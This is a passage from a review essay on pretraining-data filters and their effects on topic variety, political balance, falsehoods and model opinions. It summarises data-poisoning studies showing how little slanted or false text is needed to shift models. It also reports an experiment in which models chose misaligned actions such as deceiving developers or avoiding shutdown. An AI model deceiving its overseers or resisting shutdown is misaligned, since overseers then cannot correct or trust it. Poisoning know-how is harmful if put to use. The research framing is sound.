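### The subjects that remain, and the reasons for rejecting a page

Besides favouring history, culture and politics, FineWeb-Edu's classifier concentrated the collection on fewer subjects. In *CuraWeb*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) sorted 50 million documents from each of several collections into 26 broad topics and calculated the entropy of the topic shares. Each entropy can be converted into an effective number of topics, which works like the effective number of views.

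| Collection | Effective number of topics |
|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 21.7 |
| Nemotron-CC | 20.8 |
| DCLM | 19.8 |
| CuraWeb | 19.6 |
| Dolma 3 | 17.0 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 13.3 |

Three topics made up 48% of FineWeb-Edu. DCLM was almost as varied as the raw crawl. With a finer list of 105 topics, it was more varied than Common Crawl, with an effective number of 70 topics compared with 60. A strict filter can therefore keep a wide range of subjects, but FineWeb-Edu's narrowed the range and may have removed whole debates on business or entertainment while leaving the balance of views on school subjects unchanged.

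CuraWeb is itself a filtered collection, which the Chinese company Meituan built to keep more variety. One step in its pipeline scores pages for writing, coherence, completeness and safety, and rejects any page that scores too low on any of them. This step removed about a quarter of the pages that reached it. The team reports that most of these pages failed for formatting problems, such as garbled text or broken sentences, rather than for factual errors or the quality of their opinions.

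If this is right, most of the rejected pages contained little readable argument. None of the four scores measures accuracy or opinion, so the filter could not have rejected a page directly for either. It could still have changed the balance of views if one side's pages failed on format more often. Its effect did vary by topic: it removed pages about online communities and games at well above the average rate but barely affected pages about religion. A later step chose pages by scores for knowledge, educational value, helpfulness and reasoning, which seem more likely than the first four to favour some ways of arguing. The team did not report what kinds of opinion that step left out.

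### Political leaning in training data

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, measured opinions directly in the training data of three open models, Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, whose data did not overlap. They randomly sampled 500,000 documents from Olmo 3's main pretraining collection and 200,000 from each of the other pretraining collections, leaving out code, mathematics and non-English text. They also examined two of Olmo 3's post-training collections, one of example answers and one of preference judgements.

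Two language models labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, based on its wording, the positions it took and what it covered or omitted. "Neutral" included centrist writing and text with no political content. The last column below gives the effective number of views calculated from the left and right labels alone, so its maximum is 2.

| Collection | Documents | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-to-right ratio | Effective number of sides |
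|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 (Olmo 3, main pretraining) | 473,837 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 | 1.92 |
| Dolmino 3 (Olmo 3, last part of pretraining) | 188,107 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 | 1.94 |
| RefinedWeb (Falcon 2, pretraining) | 194,335 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 | 1.85 |
| The Pile (Pythia, pretraining) | 174,849 | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 | 1.81 |
| Example answers (Olmo 3, post-training) | 144,927 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 | 1.49 |
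| Preference judgements (Olmo 3, post-training) | 223,736 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 | 1.61 |

Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every collection, and the imbalance was by far the largest in post-training data. Developers assemble that data separately, so the filters they apply to web pages cannot be the main reason for its larger imbalance.

The true ratios may be higher. In a test on news articles that people had labelled, the two models together recognised 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, and usually classified the rest as neutral. A filter trained on a language model's ratings would favour left-leaning articles if that model rated neutral articles higher and also mistook more left-leaning articles for neutral ones. This is only a possibility, since FineWeb-Edu's instructions give no points for neutrality.

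Ceron and colleagues also checked, without relying on the models, which news outlets the politically slanted pages came from. Of the pages from outlets with a known leaning, 80% to 86% came from left-leaning ones. This adds little evidence, because 74 of the 94 outlets on their list (79%) leaned left.

The two sides also wrote about partly different subjects. Left-leaning documents more often covered minority rights, renewable energy and affordable housing, while right-leaning documents more often covered taxation, Christianity and gun laws. A filter that favours certain subjects could therefore change the ratio between the two sides even if it treated them equally on each subject.

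The team then measured opinions on eight policy issues: social welfare, environmental protection, civil rights and minority protections, openness in foreign policy, free markets, public spending cuts, law and order, and limits on migration. A language model marked whether each political document supported or opposed each policy. The score for a collection was

(supporting − opposing) / (supporting + opposing)

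which runs from −1 to 1. A score of 0.5 means that 75% of the documents that took a side were in favour.

All the collections leaned the same way on all eight issues. For example, they favoured more welfare and environmental protection, and opposed free-market policies and limits on migration. Correlations between any two pretraining collections' scores across the eight issues were at least 0.93 and averaged 0.96. Ceron and colleagues concluded that curation largely preserves the direction of a collection's political lean but changes its strength on some issues. The Pile and RefinedWeb, which they describe as the least curated, both differed significantly from the two Olmo 3 collections on foreign policy and free markets. On free markets, one pair's lean was about twice as strong as the other's.

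Finally, they compared each model's positions with those in its training data. They gave each model 239 statements from voting-advice websites in seven European countries, such as a call for free childcare at least three days a week. The model answered each statement 2,160 times, 30 times for every combination of six wordings and twelve instructions. The average correlation was 0.88. Between the Olmo 3 base model and its main pretraining collection it was already 0.92, and after post-training it was 0.93 to 0.96. For Pythia it was 0.66, which was not statistically significant, partly because the model gave many unusable answers.

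### Does the similarity between collections rule out narrowing?

If different filters had large and different effects on political opinion, the collections should have differed more than they did. This is the best evidence that the choice of filter does not strongly change the balance between left and right, but it is weaker evidence that filtering itself does not narrow the range of views.

All four pretraining collections that Ceron and colleagues compared had already been filtered. According to the survey in *AboutMe*, the Pile's developers used a classifier trained on Reddit-linked pages, and RefinedWeb's developers used DeepMind's rules. The comparison included no unfiltered web text, so if all the filters penalised the same views, the collections would still look alike.

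A correlation would also miss narrowing, which would appear as a stronger lean in the same direction. Suppose the unfiltered web had scores of 0.5, 0.2 and −0.3 on three issues, and a filter changed them to 0.75, 0.3 and −0.45. The correlation would be 1, because each new score is 1.5 times the original, but the minority's share on the first issue would have fallen from 25% to 12.5%. The differences in the strength of the lean are therefore more informative than the correlation of 0.96.

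Those differences do not clearly point towards narrowing. Both Olmo 2 and Olmo 3 finished pretraining on a more heavily filtered collection than the one they started with. From the earlier collection to the later one, the left-to-right ratio fell slightly in Olmo 3, from 1.77 to 1.66, but rose in Olmo 2, from about 2.8 to 3.1 by Ceron and colleagues' counts. The later collections also drew on different sources, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of filtering, but it gives no sign that stricter selection consistently favours one side.

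Left and right are also a poor measure of dissent. On every issue in the Pile and RefinedWeb, the less common side had at least a fifth of the documents that took a position. The survival of minorities this large is weak evidence about what happens to a view that starts with a 5% share. Libertarians and religious conservatives both count as right-leaning, although they disagree on many policies. The measure also misses most scientific and medical disputes. A page arguing that the theory of gravity needs changing to explain galaxies and a page defending dark matter would both count as neutral, so a filter could remove every page of the first kind without changing any of these figures.

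The correlation between models and data is also limited as evidence because the collections are so similar that a model's positions will match those in almost any of them. Olmo 3's base model has a correlation of 0.92 with Dolma 3, which has a correlation of 0.96 with RefinedWeb. The model's correlation with RefinedWeb, which it was not trained on, must therefore be at least 0.76. The estimates are also imprecise because they rest on only eight issues. The 95% confidence interval for Falcon 2, for example, runs from 0.46 to 0.98. Ceron and colleagues say that their results do not show that changing the data would change the model.

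They also cite an earlier study of political bias in C4, by You, Lee and colleagues (2026), which they say searched for keywords on very specific topics. Such a search is a narrow basis for judging how C4's filters affected opinion in general.

### Publishers that block crawlers

The balance of opinion in a collection also depends on which sites a crawler can reach. A website can use a file called robots.txt to ask particular crawlers to stay away, and many publishers have done this with AI companies' crawlers since OpenAI announced in August 2023 that its crawler would respect such requests. In *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) checked these files for 3,668 news outlets that the website Media Bias/Fact Check had rated.

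| Rating of the outlet | Share blocking OpenAI's crawler |
|---|---|
| Politically neutral | 58.0% |
| Left-leaning | 19.6% |
| Right-leaning | 4.1% |
| High factual accuracy | 55.4% |
| Mixed factual accuracy | 8.4% |
| Low factual accuracy | 3.7% |

When news outlets block AI crawlers, the effect is like that of a filter that removes some political leanings more than others. Crawlers can still reach 42% of neutral outlets, 80% of left-leaning ones and 96% of right-leaning ones. If a collection consisted entirely of news and lost pages in these proportions, a left-to-right ratio of 2.55 would fall to about 2.1, and the collection would lose a larger share of its neutral reporting than of either side's. The effect on a real collection would be smaller because news is only a small part of the web. It would also differ between developers, because some publishers, including *The Times* and *Le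 Monde*, block most AI crawlers but allow OpenAI's under licensing agreements.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found signs of such a shift in FineWeb. Between its 2020 and 2025 crawls, the share of text from outlets with high factual accuracy fell from 0.46% to 0.26%. The share of strongly partisan content rose by 29% on the right and 19% on the left, relative to 2020. FineWeb uses the same filters for each crawl, so the filters alone are unlikely to have caused the change. But partisan sites may also have published more in those years, and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti did not separate the effect of that increase from the effect of blocking.

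The text that quality filters prefer may be especially likely to be lost when sites block crawlers. By August 2025, sites had blocked Common Crawl from the pages that supplied more than 20% of the FineWeb-Edu text collected before 2024. So far this has not lowered the average educational score of new crawls, and the share of FineWeb text that scored high enough for FineWeb-Edu rose from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% afterwards.

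Crawler blocking complicates comparisons between collections of different ages. Dolma 3 is newer than the Pile and RefinedWeb, and it has a lower ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning content than either. Its filters could be responsible, but so could left-leaning outlets blocking crawlers, or a different choice of sources.

### How to measure a filter's effect on opinion

Comparing the same crawl before and after a single filter would avoid this problem. Dodge and colleagues have already published C4 in three versions that would allow this: with all of its filters, without the blocklist, and with no filtering except for language. FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu would also work. None of the audits described here labelled the opinions in a collection both before and after a filter, but a researcher could do so with the method that Ceron and colleagues used. They took about a day per 100,000 documents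 to label left and right on one graphics processor, so two samples of 200,000 documents each would take about four days.

Measuring rare views would take more work. In the RefinedWeb sample of about 194,000 documents, only 514 took a side on migration. A view expressed in 5% of those would appear in about 26 documents, and if a filter halved its share, the drop to 13 would be hard to distinguish from chance. A researcher would first need to search for documents on each question, then label the specific positions in them instead of sorting them into left and right.

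## Does filtering make a model say fewer false things?

Even if a filter kept only true documents, a model trained on them would still make false statements. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) discusses several causes of error, including three that matter here. A model can repeat a falsehood from its training text, guess at something the text barely covered, or reason badly about a question it has enough information to answer. Filtering directly affects only repeated falsehoods, but it can also affect guessing indirectly by changing which facts appear in the text and how often.

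### Errors that a clean corpus would not prevent

A language model may guess when asked for a person's birthday, because a birthday follows no pattern and the model can't work it out from other facts. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

Kalai and colleagues prove that base models will make errors of this kind even if every training document is true. They start from an easier task, which is to judge whether a given statement is valid. Any language model can do this, because it assigns a probability to every statement, and a researcher can count the statements above some threshold as the ones it judges valid. On an equal mix of true statements and random false ones, and leaving out some correction terms that are usually small,

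rate of false output ≳ 2 × rate of wrong judgements

For facts without a pattern, such as birthdays, the rate of false output is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. That share indicates how many facts are missing from the text altogether, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. The bound applies to models whose probabilities match their training text. A model can avoid these errors by answering "I don't know" more often than the text does, which post-training can teach. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which contains an earlier version of this result, adds that there is no such statistical reason for errors on facts that appear more than once.

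Filtering can increase guessing by removing most or all of the pages that state a fact. Suppose a fact appears on 20 web pages, and a filter has a 10% chance of keeping each page. The fact has a 12% chance of disappearing and a 27% chance of surviving on only one page. The model may learn the facts that survive on several pages more reliably, as it did with Gu and colleagues' invented biographies. Whether users then get fewer false answers depends on which facts they ask about.

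Errors of reasoning depend less on the training text. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many times the letter D appears in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, spelled out the word and correctly counted one D. Models process text as tokens that often contain several letters, which makes counting letters hard, and filtering out bad web pages would not change that.

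### Do true pages score higher?

A quality filter would make a model repeat fewer falsehoods if false pages tended to score lower than true ones. But GPT-3's filter scored news articles from reliable and unreliable outlets the same. More recent classifiers' scores also depend on features unrelated to truth.

In their test of Wikipedia-style rewriting, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz scored 100,000 random FineWeb pages before and after the rewrite. They used FineWeb-Edu's classifier and two Nvidia classifiers, all of which score pages from 0 to 5. The last column below shows how many pages originally scored 2 or less but reached the usual threshold of 3 after rewriting.

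| Classifier | Average score, original | Average score, rewritten | Pages that newly passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| Nvidia, Mixtral version | 1.17 | 1.60 | over 7% |
| Nvidia, Nemotron version | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The paper's abstract gives about 7% for FineWeb-Edu instead of 6%. In a further test of that classifier, with 20,000 pages from each of 26 subject areas, rewriting raised the average score in every area. A page that makes a false claim would be more likely to pass after such a rewrite, even though the claim would still be false. Style is only part of what the classifiers measure, since most pages that failed before rewriting still failed afterwards. The rewriting model probably also introduced some errors.

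Some of the problem comes from the large model whose ratings the classifier imitates. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had master's students rate 100 pages using the FineWeb-Edu instructions, with three students rating each page. Their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than those of the Llama model that did the labelling. The gap may be smaller on ordinary pages, because the researchers selected pages whose scores had changed most after rewriting. The students were rating educational value, so the gap is little evidence of whether the model detects false claims.

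*Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) describes a pipeline that favours educational pages, and lists as a limitation that the pipeline doesn't check facts and so may keep misinformation. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) traces a page of computer-generated nonsense into FineWeb, and concludes that developers also need to check whether text is correct or where it comes from.

Filters could still reduce falsehoods indirectly. FineWeb-Edu's classifier favours academic writing and reference articles, which probably contain fewer false statements per page than comment threads. The size of this benefit is uncertain, but a researcher could estimate it by fact-checking random samples of claims from the same crawl before and after filtering.

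### What gains on tests show

Filtering often raises scores on standard tests. In *TBDFiltering* (2026), Google's Gemma 3 models trained from scratch on 172 billion tokens of filtered web text did significantly better on eight common tests than models trained on a random selection. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) reports that further training an existing seven-billion-parameter model on filtered Romanian text gave consistent gains over training it on the same amount of unfiltered text. In *FinerWeb-10BT* (2025), removing low-quality lines instead of whole pages gave small models higher accuracy on the common-sense test HellaSwag with up to 25% less data.

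FineWeb-Edu's filter raised a model's MMLU score from 33% to 37%, which means fewer wrong answers on that test but is not evidence that the model repeated fewer falsehoods. MMLU questions have four options, so if a model either knows the answer or guesses at random, it knew about 11% of the answers without the filter and 16% with it. It probably guessed less often because it had trained on more text about school subjects. The gain may not extend to other subjects, since *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) found that selecting text to resemble the tests raises scores. It may also shrink with scale. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), unfiltered text beat every filtered version once the model was large enough and trained for long enough.

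In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained one model with 1.5 billion parameters on a version of C4 made without its blocklist. They trained others of the same size on that text after a quality classifier had removed the lowest-scoring pages. The classifier's reference set was Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. They gave every model the same further training on question answering and tested it on questions from several fields. The table shows the percentage change in score compared with the model trained on all the text.

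| Text kept | All questions | Biomedical | Academic | Wikipedia | Books |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 91% | +2.5 | +6.1 | +6.4 | +1.2 | −2.2 |
| 84% | +1.0 | +3.7 | −0.3 | −1.2 | −4.0 |
| 73% | +1.2 | +1.8 | +1.0 | −0.3 | −3.5 |
| 46% | +0.7 | +1.7 | +0.8 | −1.2 | −6.7 |
| 73% (best-scoring pages removed instead) | −3.1 | −2.2 | −2.7 | −5.0 | +2.1 |

Removing the worst 9% of pages helped most, and stricter filters lost much of the gain. Answers to questions about books got worse at every level of filtering, even though books were in the reference set. Biomedical and academic questions gained the most from the mildest filter, although the classifier gave low scores to text from those fields. If the filter had helped by favouring the most accurate text, a stricter cut-off should have helped more. It seems more likely that the gain came from removing junk, and that further filtering mostly removed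 useful text.

Longpre and colleagues did not test truthfulness, which requires different questions from the ones they used. The best-known test is *TruthfulQA* (2021), a set of 817 questions that measures how often models repeat common misconceptions. In the original study, even the most truthful GPT-3 set-up scored well below the human average in almost every category. A useful experiment would give these questions to base models trained on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same crawl. If the filtered model did better than the unfiltered one on MMLU but not on TruthfulQA, filtering would have reduced its guessing without reducing the misconceptions it repeats.

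### Filters aimed at a subject

A filter can have a more precise effect if a developer can define what it should remove. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, removed text about weapons of mass destruction that a classifier had marked as harmful. They trained models from scratch in pairs, one on filtered text and the other on the same number of unfiltered documents.

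Filtering lowered accuracy on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over chance. The model showed no significant loss in general knowledge, ordinary chemistry and biology, prose or code. Mathematics results varied more with the filter's threshold, but also showed no significant loss at the chosen setting.

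Filtering can therefore reduce what a model knows about one subject while leaving its knowledge of related subjects largely intact. The filtering was not meant to make the model more truthful about the subject, and wrong answers on the hazardous-knowledge test rose from 66.3% to 69.2% because the model had to guess more often. To make a model more accurate about vaccines, for example, a developer would have to remove the false claims and keep the true ones. This is harder than removing a whole subject because pages with false claims use much the same vocabulary as pages with true ones.

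*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) used a more precise method on post-training datasets, which are smaller than pretraining datasets. The researchers split documents into separate claims, removed those a filter judged incorrect, merged the rest into a new training set, and measured how often the resulting models made things up. Checking trillions of tokens of pretraining text this way would take far more compute.

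### How much misinformation would a filter have to remove?

Small amounts of false text in training data can make a model say more false things. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues replaced one token in every 100,000 of the Pile with medical misinformation, and the models trained on it were more likely to make medical errors. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review that cites the study, reports a 4.8% increase in harmful answers.

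The affected models did as well as unaffected ones on the standard medical tests, so a model can become less truthful without any change in the scores developers use to choose filters. Alber and colleagues had more success comparing the models' answers with a database of established medical relationships, which caught 91.9% of the harmful content.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much text slanted toward one of two competing companies would get through the filters used for Olmo 3. The quality classifier kept 47% of the pages with slanted text that reached it. The pipeline's filters together kept only 5.5% of such pages, but they also kept only 7.2% of similar pages without the slanted text, so the slant's share of the remaining text would hardly fall.

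Graf and colleagues then trained models on web text containing trace amounts of the slanted material. They measured how often each model gave a higher probability to a sentence favouring the promoted company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. For a base model with 1.3 billion parameters, this rate rose by 19 percentage points with the largest amount of slanted text, by 19 with a tenth as much, and by 11 with a hundredth as much. If false claims behave the same way, a filter that removes 90% of them might barely change what a model of this size says. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, was much more sensitive to the amount, and its rate rose by 19, 10 and 3 points respectively.

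Post-training did more than this amount of filtering would have. After the 1.3-billion-parameter model learned to follow instructions from ordinary examples, only 2 to 3 points of the shift remained. Smaller models kept more of it. Kalai and colleagues also cite evidence that post-training reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Filtering out repeated falsehoods may therefore make little difference to the finished assistant. However, Graf and colleagues measured brand preferences, and false beliefs might be harder to remove.

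### Can a model learn which sources to trust?

Some researchers think a model can learn to discount unreliable text, in which case filtering might be unnecessary or even harmful. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) proposes that models group writers who share features, and use the groups to tell true statements from false ones. For instance, a model might learn that people who write like encyclopaedia editors tend to agree about facts. It would need examples of both reliable and unreliable writers to learn the difference between them.

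*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) tested a similar idea by fine-tuning a 2.8-billion-parameter model in two stages. In the first stage, the model trained on statements that matched made-up names to famous people, and on questions and answers about those names. Each statement began with one of two meaningless tags. Statements with one tag always agreed with the answers, and statements with the other never did. In the second stage, the model trained on statements about new names, with the same two tags but no questions or answers.

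The model then answered questions about the new names better if the statement had carried the reliable tag. Nothing in the second stage showed which tag was reliable, so the model must have learned this in the first. The difference was small but statistically significant. It first became noticeable at one billion parameters and grew with model size. But when the researchers asked directly who a made-up name referred to, the model did better on statements with a third tag it had never seen than on those with the reliable tag. The researchers could not explain why. The web also gives much weaker clues than a tag that is always right or always wrong. Labelling documents by source might strengthen those clues.

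*Formality is Favored* (2024) found that when training texts contradict each other, models tend to follow the more formal and better-presented one. Presentation is usually a reasonable guide to accuracy, but a model that relies on it can learn a false claim because it is better written than the true one. Quality classifiers have a similar bias.

Research on toxic language gives some support to the claim that models need to see bad text to recognise it. When Longpre and colleagues removed toxic pages from the training data, models produced less toxic text but also became worse at identifying it. The models that identified it best were trained on data from which the researchers had removed the least toxic pages instead. The same may not be true of falsehoods, because many false claims can't be recognised from their wording the way insults can. A model can also learn about a false claim from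 pages that refute it, and a filter could keep those pages while removing the ones that assert the claim.

Without any clues about the source, training favours the truth only in some circumstances. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained models from scratch on mathematics problems with equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions. In some datasets the mistakes were random. In others, every wrong solution to a given type of problem followed the same false rule. Krestnikov measured

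share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(wrongᵢ))

where P is the probability the model gives to a solution and the sum covers every wrong solution that the method for generating mistakes could produce. A model that merely copied the frequencies in its training text would score 50%.

| Parameters | Share with random mistakes | Share with one consistent false rule |
|---|---|---|
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% |
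| 418 million | 56.8% | 50.2% |
| 1.12 billion | 55.5% | 49.5% |
| 3.08 billion | 56.6% | 49.3% |

The models slightly preferred correct solutions when the mistakes were random, but did not prefer them when the mistakes were consistent. The larger models also differed in design and data, so the table does not show how the preference changes with size. With one other false rule, which affected only the first multiplication in each problem, models preferred the correct solution 55.6% of the time. Krestnikov withdrew an earlier explanation, that models prefer truth because it is easier to compress, after further experiments failed to support it.

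The usual test exaggerates a model's preference for the correct answer because it compares that answer with only one wrong one. It put the preference at 87% for the smallest model in the table. If mistakes take many forms, each form is rare, so the correct answer is more likely than any one of them even if the model has only copied how often each answer appears in its training data.

Scattered mistakes do limited harm. Even with four random errors for every correct solution, the correct one kept 36% of the probability, compared with 20% if the model had copied the frequencies. Misconceptions that thousands of pages repeat in the same form are more like the consistent false rule, where the model's preference depended heavily on how common the rule was. The model preferred the false rule in 72% of comparisons when it made up 60% of the solutions, and in 90% when it made up 80%. A filter that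 made such a misconception rarer would help. But if a filter removes more of a correct minority view than of the mistaken majority view, it makes the model more likely to state the falsehood.

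## Does a narrower training set give a model narrower views?

Ceron and colleagues found that models' positions on policy closely match those in their training data, but this correlation doesn't show that changing the data would change a model's positions. To test that, researchers have to alter the text and keep everything else the same. Several teams have done so, but mostly by adding text that favours one side, whereas a filter removes text.

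### Training a model on more of one side

The most detailed work of this kind concerns Chinese state media. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, started with Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters that had seen very little Chinese text. They trained copies of it on up to 64,000 further Chinese documents of one of three kinds:

- newspaper articles that the government had scripted
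- other articles from state-controlled media, matched to the scripted ones by topic, year and length
- ordinary Chinese web pages

The researchers used the same English examples to train every copy of the model to follow instructions, then asked each copy 144 questions about China's leaders, institutions and political system. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the answer from a copy trained without the extra Chinese text. If the extra text had no effect, GPT-4o would judge the answer more favourable about 50% of the time.

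All three kinds of text made the answers more favourable, and the scripted articles had the largest effect. After training on 6,400 of them, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on web pages answered that it is. The model trained on unscripted state media answered that it is not and described a hybrid system, while the one trained on scripted articles called China a democracy. Because the two sets of articles covered similar events in the same language, the difference in the models' answers probably comes from how the scripted articles presented those events.

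In the rest of the paper, the researchers look for the same influence in commercial models, whose training data is secret. They searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public web dataset that its creators had already cleaned, and found that 3.1 million documents shared long passages with articles that the state had scripted or selected. These made up only 1.6% of all the documents, but 3% to 24% of those that mentioned certain leaders or political institutions. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news website, so blocking such sites would miss most of this text. When given the first half of phrases typical of state media, commercial models completed between 3% and almost 10% of them nearly word for word, which suggests that the models had trained on similar documents.

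The team also put the same questions to commercial models in Chinese and in English. Human judges, who did not know which answer was which, found GPT-3.5's Chinese answer more favourable on 75% of questions about China and 53% of other questions. Several commercial models showed the same pattern on real users' questions about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. The team then compared 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language. Where the press was less free, models' answers were more favourable to the country in the local language than in English.

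State control of the media both adds and removes text, because censors delete criticism before a crawler can collect it. The comparisons between languages are therefore the closest real parallel to a filter that removes one side of an argument. But they show only correlations, and languages differ in many other ways. Waight and colleagues say none of their experiments can fully show how a commercial model would answer if it had never seen the products of state media control.

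An older experiment mostly found smaller effects. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, gave two early models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, further training on six collections of similar size. News outlets and Reddit each supplied one left-leaning, one right-leaning and one centre collection. The team first removed hateful posts, to test whether clean text could also shift a model's politics. They scored the models with the political compass test, which asks whether they agree or disagree with 62 statements and gives a social and an economic score, each between −10 and 10.

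The models generally shifted toward the political leaning of the text they were trained on, but most of the shifts were small. In the largest, left-leaning Reddit posts moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 (conservative) to −3.03 (liberal). Feng and colleagues also built hate speech and misinformation detectors from versions of RoBERTa trained on different text. The choice of text hardly affected the detectors' overall accuracy, but it changed how they treated different social groups and news sources.

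These experiments measured which way a model leans, which can change without narrowing the model's range of views. If 60% of its answers support a policy and 40% oppose it, the effective number of views is 1.96. That number stays the same if the shares swap, but falls to 1.38 if the split becomes 90% to 10%. None of these teams counted how often each position came up when the model answered the same question many times, so their results show that training data affects a model's default answers, but not how much the range shrinks.

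### Removing text about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) removed text from training data and measured the effect on models' behaviour. Their paper, *Alignment Pretraining*, tests whether models behave badly partly because they were trained on so much text about AI systems that behave badly. The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 500 billion tokens of DCLM's web text, then on 50 billion tokens of longer, higher-quality documents.

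For one model, the researchers used a word list to remove documents that discussed AI or negatively portrayed other intelligent non-human characters. The list flagged 9.3% of the main training text, which they replaced by repeating documents that had passed. For two other models, they kept all the original text and added machine-written documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved either badly or well. They then gave each base model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned, meaning that it went against what the developers intended. The misaligned action might be to deceive the developers or avoid being shut down.

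The team drew the scenarios from articles and textbooks. The added documents covered situations like those in the article scenarios, but the team wrote none for the textbook scenarios.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, article scenarios | Misaligned choices, textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Text about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
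| Text about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Removing text did change what the models chose by default, which is direct evidence that a filter can do this. But adding a small amount of the desired text had a much larger effect. A model that had both treatments did about as well as one that had only the added text, so filtering contributed little beyond the addition. One possible reason is that the word list filtered by subject rather than position, so it removed favourable accounts of AI along with unfavourable ones. The model's choices then depended on the rest of its training text.

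The team then gave the models identical post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. Differences caused by pretraining data can therefore survive post-training, but they can also reverse. The model trained on extra text about badly behaved AI did worse than the unfiltered model before post-training and better afterwards.

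Choosing an action in a scenario is not the same as holding an opinion. Every model in the experiment also started from text that DCLM's quality classifier had already selected, so the results are about removing a subject from filtered text and don't show what the quality filter itself did.

### What adding text can show about removing it

If a model's default views depended only on each view's share of the training text, adding text for one side would have the same effect as removing text for the other. Suppose a collection has 900 pages for view A and 100 for view B. Removing half of B's pages and doubling A's pages both reduce B's share from 10% to 5.3%. In that case, an experiment that adds text would be a fair test of the effect of filtering text out.

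But one collection would still have 50 pages for view B and the other 100, and a model may never learn a view that rarely appears in its training data. Experiments that add text therefore probably understate how much a filter can reduce a model's ability to describe or argue for a view.

These experiments may also overstate the effect on a model's default views. Waight and colleagues gave Llama 2 the Chinese articles at the end of its training, and note that later text influences a model more. Tice and colleagues likewise got most of the benefit of their added text by using it only in the last tenth of training. A filter changes the mix throughout training. Scripted articles are also unusually uniform, and Waight and colleagues expect institutions to have the most influence when they phrase their key ideas consistently and the model has seen little other text in the language. Krestnikov's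 experiments on mathematical mistakes support the point about consistency, since models copied one consistent error far more readily than scattered ones. The dissenting pages that a quality filter discards are probably much more varied, and they are mostly in English, where the model has plenty of other text.

The size of the change matters too. Filter X lowered view B's share from 25% to 19% in the earlier example. Training on thousands of articles that all take the same side is a much larger change.

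Nobody appears to have published the most direct test, which would compare the opinions of two base models that differ only in the quality filter. Existing comparisons of filtered and less filtered text measure performance. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026), for example, examines whether strict filtering of German text throws away useful diversity. It reports that models did better when trained several times on a small, strictly filtered set than when trained once on a larger, looser one. A model could perform better and still express fewer opinions.

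Models that match images with text provide a loose parallel. *FineVision* (2025) cites work by Pouget and colleagues, who kept only the English image-caption pairs from a web collection. This raised scores on the usual tests, which centre on Western countries, but made the model worse at understanding other cultures and at recognising images from poorer groups. However, the filter selected by language rather than quality, and the work did not measure opinions.

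Cost may be one reason the experiment is missing. Each of Tice and colleagues' models took about 20,000 hours on a high-end graphics processor. But the small models that developers use to choose filters are much cheaper. A researcher could ask a pair like Penedo and colleagues' each contested question many times.

### How much does post-training narrow the answers?

Without that experiment, most of the evidence comes from finished assistants, and post-training may have narrowed their answers more than any filter did. The clearest way to check is to compare an assistant with its base model, since both have the same pretraining data.

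Karouzos, Tan and Aletras did this in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), using the seven-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, whose developers released a copy of the model after every stage. They gave each copy prompts from 15 sets of tasks, including summaries, mathematics, stories and questions about values, and collected 16 answers to each prompt. They converted each answer into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, then calculated the average distance between the lists. The table shows how much of the base model's variety each stage removed or restored.

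| Version of Olmo 3 | Example answers | Preference judgements | Rewards | Variety left |
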